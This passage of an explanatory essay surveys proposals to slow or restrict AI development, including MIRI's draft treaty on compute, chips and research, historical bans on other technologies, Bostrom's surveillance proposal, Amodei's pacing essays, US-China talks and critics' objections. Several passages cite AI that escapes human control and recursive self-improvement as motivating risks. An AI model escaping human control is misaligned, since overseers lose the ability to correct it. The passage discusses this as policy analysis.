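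Governments could lower the cap every year to keep up with better algorithms. If algorithms improved 3× a year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10²¹ after five years, and more harmless work would become illegal each year. Slowing research on algorithms could work better. If restrictions reduced progress from 3× a year to 1.5×, the original cap would last 17 years instead of 6.3.

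### MIRI's draft agreement

This is why the draft from MIRI restricts research as well as compute. Its aim is to prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every intellectual task) until they can do so safely, which might take decades. The main terms are:

- **Training.** Nobody may use more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model. Developers need approval and monitoring for anything between 10²² and 10²⁴.
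- **Chips.** Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Intelligence agencies and police would track down existing chips, and inspectors would watch how owners use them.
- **Research.** Countries ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.
- **Enforcement.** The United States and China lead the coalition, and each can check the other for itself. Members put export controls on countries that stay outside, and can impose sanctions on anyone who keeps working toward superintelligence. If that fails, they can use other means to disrupt the work.

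People could go on using existing AI, and companies could still develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

Under the limit of 16 chips, someone could secretly do a training run that should have had approval, but would have to hide for a long time to break the main cap. By a rough calculation, if each chip does about 10¹⁵ operations a second during training, 16 of them would pass the approval threshold of 10²² FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach the cap of 10²⁴. After two and a half years of progress at 3× a year, however, one chip could do what 16 do now. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

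Restricting research means watching far fewer people. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to contribute to the banned research. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that the medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be a sign of illegal research.

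The ban seems more practical than it first sounds, but it may be hard to keep narrow. Much of the work that makes a model safer or cheaper to run also makes it more capable. And once AI agents can do a good share of AI research, a list of skilled people will no longer cover everyone who could break the ban.

### Objections to the agreement

The governments concerned don't want it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest starting with smaller steps, such as measures to build confidence between countries. But smaller steps might not achieve much. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

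Scher and colleagues argue that a government that waits until the danger is clearer will have a harder job. Once somebody has trained an AI that can automate AI research, a cap on training no longer helps much, because the owner only has to run it. Inspectors would need to know what every large group of chips was doing, not just whether it was training a new model. METR's finding that Anthropic is probably improving its models twice as fast as before suggests that this point could be close. That is a reason to act soon, but it also means the draft may already need stricter rules.

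The draft also lets countries keep their chips, so a country that openly broke the agreement could quickly start a large training run. If every country scrapped its chips and chip factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, giving other countries time to respond. Scher and colleagues decided against this because they wanted people to keep the benefits of existing AI.

Enforcement could be dangerous too. Sanctions have often failed to stop a determined government. If the coalition then sabotaged or attacked the data centres of a country with nuclear weapons, it might start the sort of war that people hope to avoid by not racing.

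Critics also worry about authoritarian government, because the agreement would have officials monitor computing and keep track of researchers. Scher and colleagues concede that rulers could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence.

That answer assumes that superintelligence is fairly near and that its makers could control it. If it's far away, people would be accepting new police powers now for a benefit that might never come. Scher and colleagues think it could be near but that its makers would probably lose control of it, so their stronger argument is the risk of extinction. They say that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the agreement, though a reader who puts the chance at one in a million could reasonably disagree.

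### Earlier attempts to hold back technology

Vinge claimed that bans on useful technology only ensure that somebody else gets it first. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), the researcher Katja Grace disputes this kind of fatalism. She lists many technologies that people have held back or barely pursued despite their apparent value, including nuclear power, geoengineering and human cloning. She also points out that such restraint can happen without a treaty, because researchers in different countries often share a sense of what is unacceptable.

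How well restraint has worked seems to depend on what the technology requires and whether other people can see a violation.

| Technology | What it requires | How visible a violation is | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Fairly high, since the plants are large and tests shake the ground | Nine states have them |
| Biological weapons | Skilled biologists and ordinary laboratory equipment | Low, since the same equipment makes vaccines | Most states joined a ban, but the Soviet Union secretly broke it |
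| Human cloning | A fertility laboratory, donated eggs and surrogate mothers | Low until a child is born | No confirmed births |
| Mirror life | Scientific advances that nobody has made yet | Low, though the early steps appear in journals | Leading researchers have called for a halt |

The biological weapons treaty is the clearest warning that countries can break a ban when nobody inspects them. The Soviet Union signed the treaty, which had no inspectors, in 1972 and went on to build an enormous weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

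Efforts to prevent human cloning have been more successful, partly because few people want it. Cloning offers governments no military advantage and companies only a small market. Even so, gene editing shows that one person can ignore a widely shared rule. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls. A court sent him to prison, but the scientific community had learned of the experiment only after the girls were born.

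Mirror life would be made of molecules that are mirror images of those in natural organisms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and recommended that nobody create them. Some of the scientists had been working toward mirror life themselves. They gave the warning when the technology was probably at least a decade away and no company depended on it. Stopping research at that stage is much easier than stopping an industry worth trillions of dollars.

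Large AI training runs now resemble nuclear weapons more than biological ones, because they need rare equipment and a lot of electricity. Small experiments on algorithms are more like biological weapons work, because they look like any other computing. If efficiency keeps improving, more of the dangerous work will look like ordinary computing too. People are also much more tempted to develop AI than to pursue cloning, because AI could bring both military power and profit.

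Even nuclear history is only partly encouraging, because governments have done better at keeping nuclear weapons from new owners than at giving up their own. Bostrom notes that everyone accepted the danger of nuclear war throughout the Cold War, and that getting rid of most of the weapons would have saved more than ten trillion dollars. Yet several decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

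### Bostrom's surveillance state

Bostrom thinks a civilization would need both stronger policing and stronger global governance to protect itself against dangerous inventions in general. Both are limited in what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition." Stronger policing alone fails if one government refuses to police its own citizens or wants to build the dangerous technology itself.

To show what the policing could involve, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted video and sound to a computer. AI flags suspicious activity to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Bostrom calculates that at $140 per person per year, the system would cover everyone in the world for less than 1% of global GDP.

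Bostrom doubts that it would work to wait and build such a system only when it becomes necessary, because building it would take many years and the warning might come too late. International agreements are slow too, since one reluctant country can hold up the others for decades.

Bostrom largely accepts the strong objection that mass surveillance and world government are themselves dangerous. Surveillance on this scale could protect a dictator from rebellion or let a majority crush unpopular ways of life. If the wrong people captured a world government, no rival country would be left to show that things could be better. Bostrom does not judge whether the benefits outweigh these dangers. He argues only that the possibility of a catastrophic invention counts in favour of such powers, and that people usually leave it out when debating them.

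He wrote about technology in general, but the amount of surveillance AI requires depends on how much compute a dangerous system needs. As long as it needs thousands of chips, inspectors can watch data centres and leave homes alone. If it could run on a laptop, only something like the freedom tag might be enough. A person who dislikes surveillance therefore has some reason to support limits on AI research, because they could keep dangerous systems from becoming small enough to run on a laptop.

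### Proposals to slow the leaders

In late 2026 the proposals with the most support from AI companies were much milder than MIRI's. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, called for slower progress but not a halt. He proposed three steps:

1. Companies give independent evaluators the same kind of access that employees have.
2. Companies and governments in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
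3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that they comply.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Current models are more useful to study, and he believes even "an extra year or two" of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

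*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a possible American law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and slower development of frontier models. According to Diario TI, a company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. Diario TI also reports that Amodei prefers thresholds based on a model's capabilities to caps on compute. Regulators could block a model that crossed a threshold without matching improvements in safety.

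If a model takes three months to train and then helps to build its successor, a company could go through four generations a year. A wait of 60 to 90 days would reduce that to about two. But the company could keep using its older models during the wait, and someone would have to decide which models are "much more capable" and which work counts as safety.

The proposed law would apply only to frontier companies. This spares start-ups a lot of paperwork, but it also exempts the latecomer in the careless-developer argument. In five years, a company far behind the frontier might be able to build what only the leaders can build today. A law could cover such a company if it applied to everyone who reached fixed capability thresholds.

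Anthropic has begun to follow some of these rules voluntarily. It has delayed its next model, a decision that *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) attributes to safety and security concerns. It also waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to build the next, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The blog argues that outsiders can't check any of this, since nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see when training begins.

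Evaluators inside an AI company could solve the problem, but only if they have enough access. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomes Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitments to them, but says neither company has provided the full access it promised, partly because each has trade secrets to protect.

A few hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News. These would restrict how capable AI becomes rather than how fast it improves. Researchers would first need a reliable way to measure how much smarter than people a system is.

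### Whether China would overtake a slower America

Amodei wants to keep the export controls and limit China's remote access to data centres because he fears that authoritarian states would get ahead. He also supports three bills in Congress, which Mowshowitz lists as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow down without losing its lead, because Chinese developers learn from American models and copy methods that American companies have already tested. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy. For example, if American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it.

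Giving up compute may also set a leader back less than it seems. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, so a company that halved its compute would lose about five months. That is still most of a six-to-seven-month lead. ChinaTalk expects such limits on compute to use up a sizable part of the American lead, but not all of it.

This suggests that a short slowdown is feasible, but not a long one. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to reach an agreement with China. If China refused, he would resume research but go as slowly as the United States could without losing. He and Amodei disagree mainly about how long it would take to make a superintelligent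 AI safe, and neither can test his answer in advance.

In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Before President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would cover ways to test advanced models and a direct channel for the two governments to warn each other of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

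According to VOA, Bessent said the two presidents agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The agreement didn't appear in any written statement. Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. A warning channel could prevent a war over a false alarm, and working together might make a larger agreement possible later. But neither government has accepted a limit on chips, training or research in these talks.

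### The case against restriction

Some critics think even the mild proposals go too far. Dean Ball works at OpenAI but writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional in a personal capacity. In it, he distinguishes two kinds of self-improvement. In weak recursion, people use a technology to make more and better versions of it, as smiths used iron tools to make iron. In strong recursion, the technology plans and builds its successor by itself. Ball wants laws that keep people in control of AI development, but sees almost no evidence that strong recursion has begun.

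He therefore opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI. He argues that a ban would hold back medicine and other sciences and make AI less safe, because companies rely on AI to monitor their agents and find security holes. He does support independent evaluators, audits and public reports of incidents. Amodei's speed limit also distinguishes AI that assists developers from AI that replaces them, so the two men are closer than their rhetoric suggests. Both face the difficulty that a company could move gradually from assistance to replacement, as people approve more and more decisions that they no longer really make.

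Advocates of open models object more to the concentration of power. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued in 2024 that rival states would steal closed models anyway, so restrictions would mainly deprive start-ups, universities and smaller countries. Widely available models also let more people find flaws and build defences. Meta has a commercial interest in this argument and has since kept the weights of a leading model private, but neither fact makes the argument wrong. The argument is strongest for models that help defenders at least as much as attackers.

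In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add that restriction is brittle. It has to work nearly everywhere, and if it fails, a society that relied on it may have few other defences. Like Toner, they would rather make society more resilient.

Scher and colleagues reply that AI will almost certainly lead to at least one technology that is catastrophic and too hard to defend against. They have no proof of this, but biological weapons are a plausible candidate. Governments could also use the months gained by a restriction to put defences in place. Toner's argument doesn't cover AI that escapes human control, so people who fear an intelligence explosion for that reason can accept what she says about criminals and terrorists and still want limits on compute.
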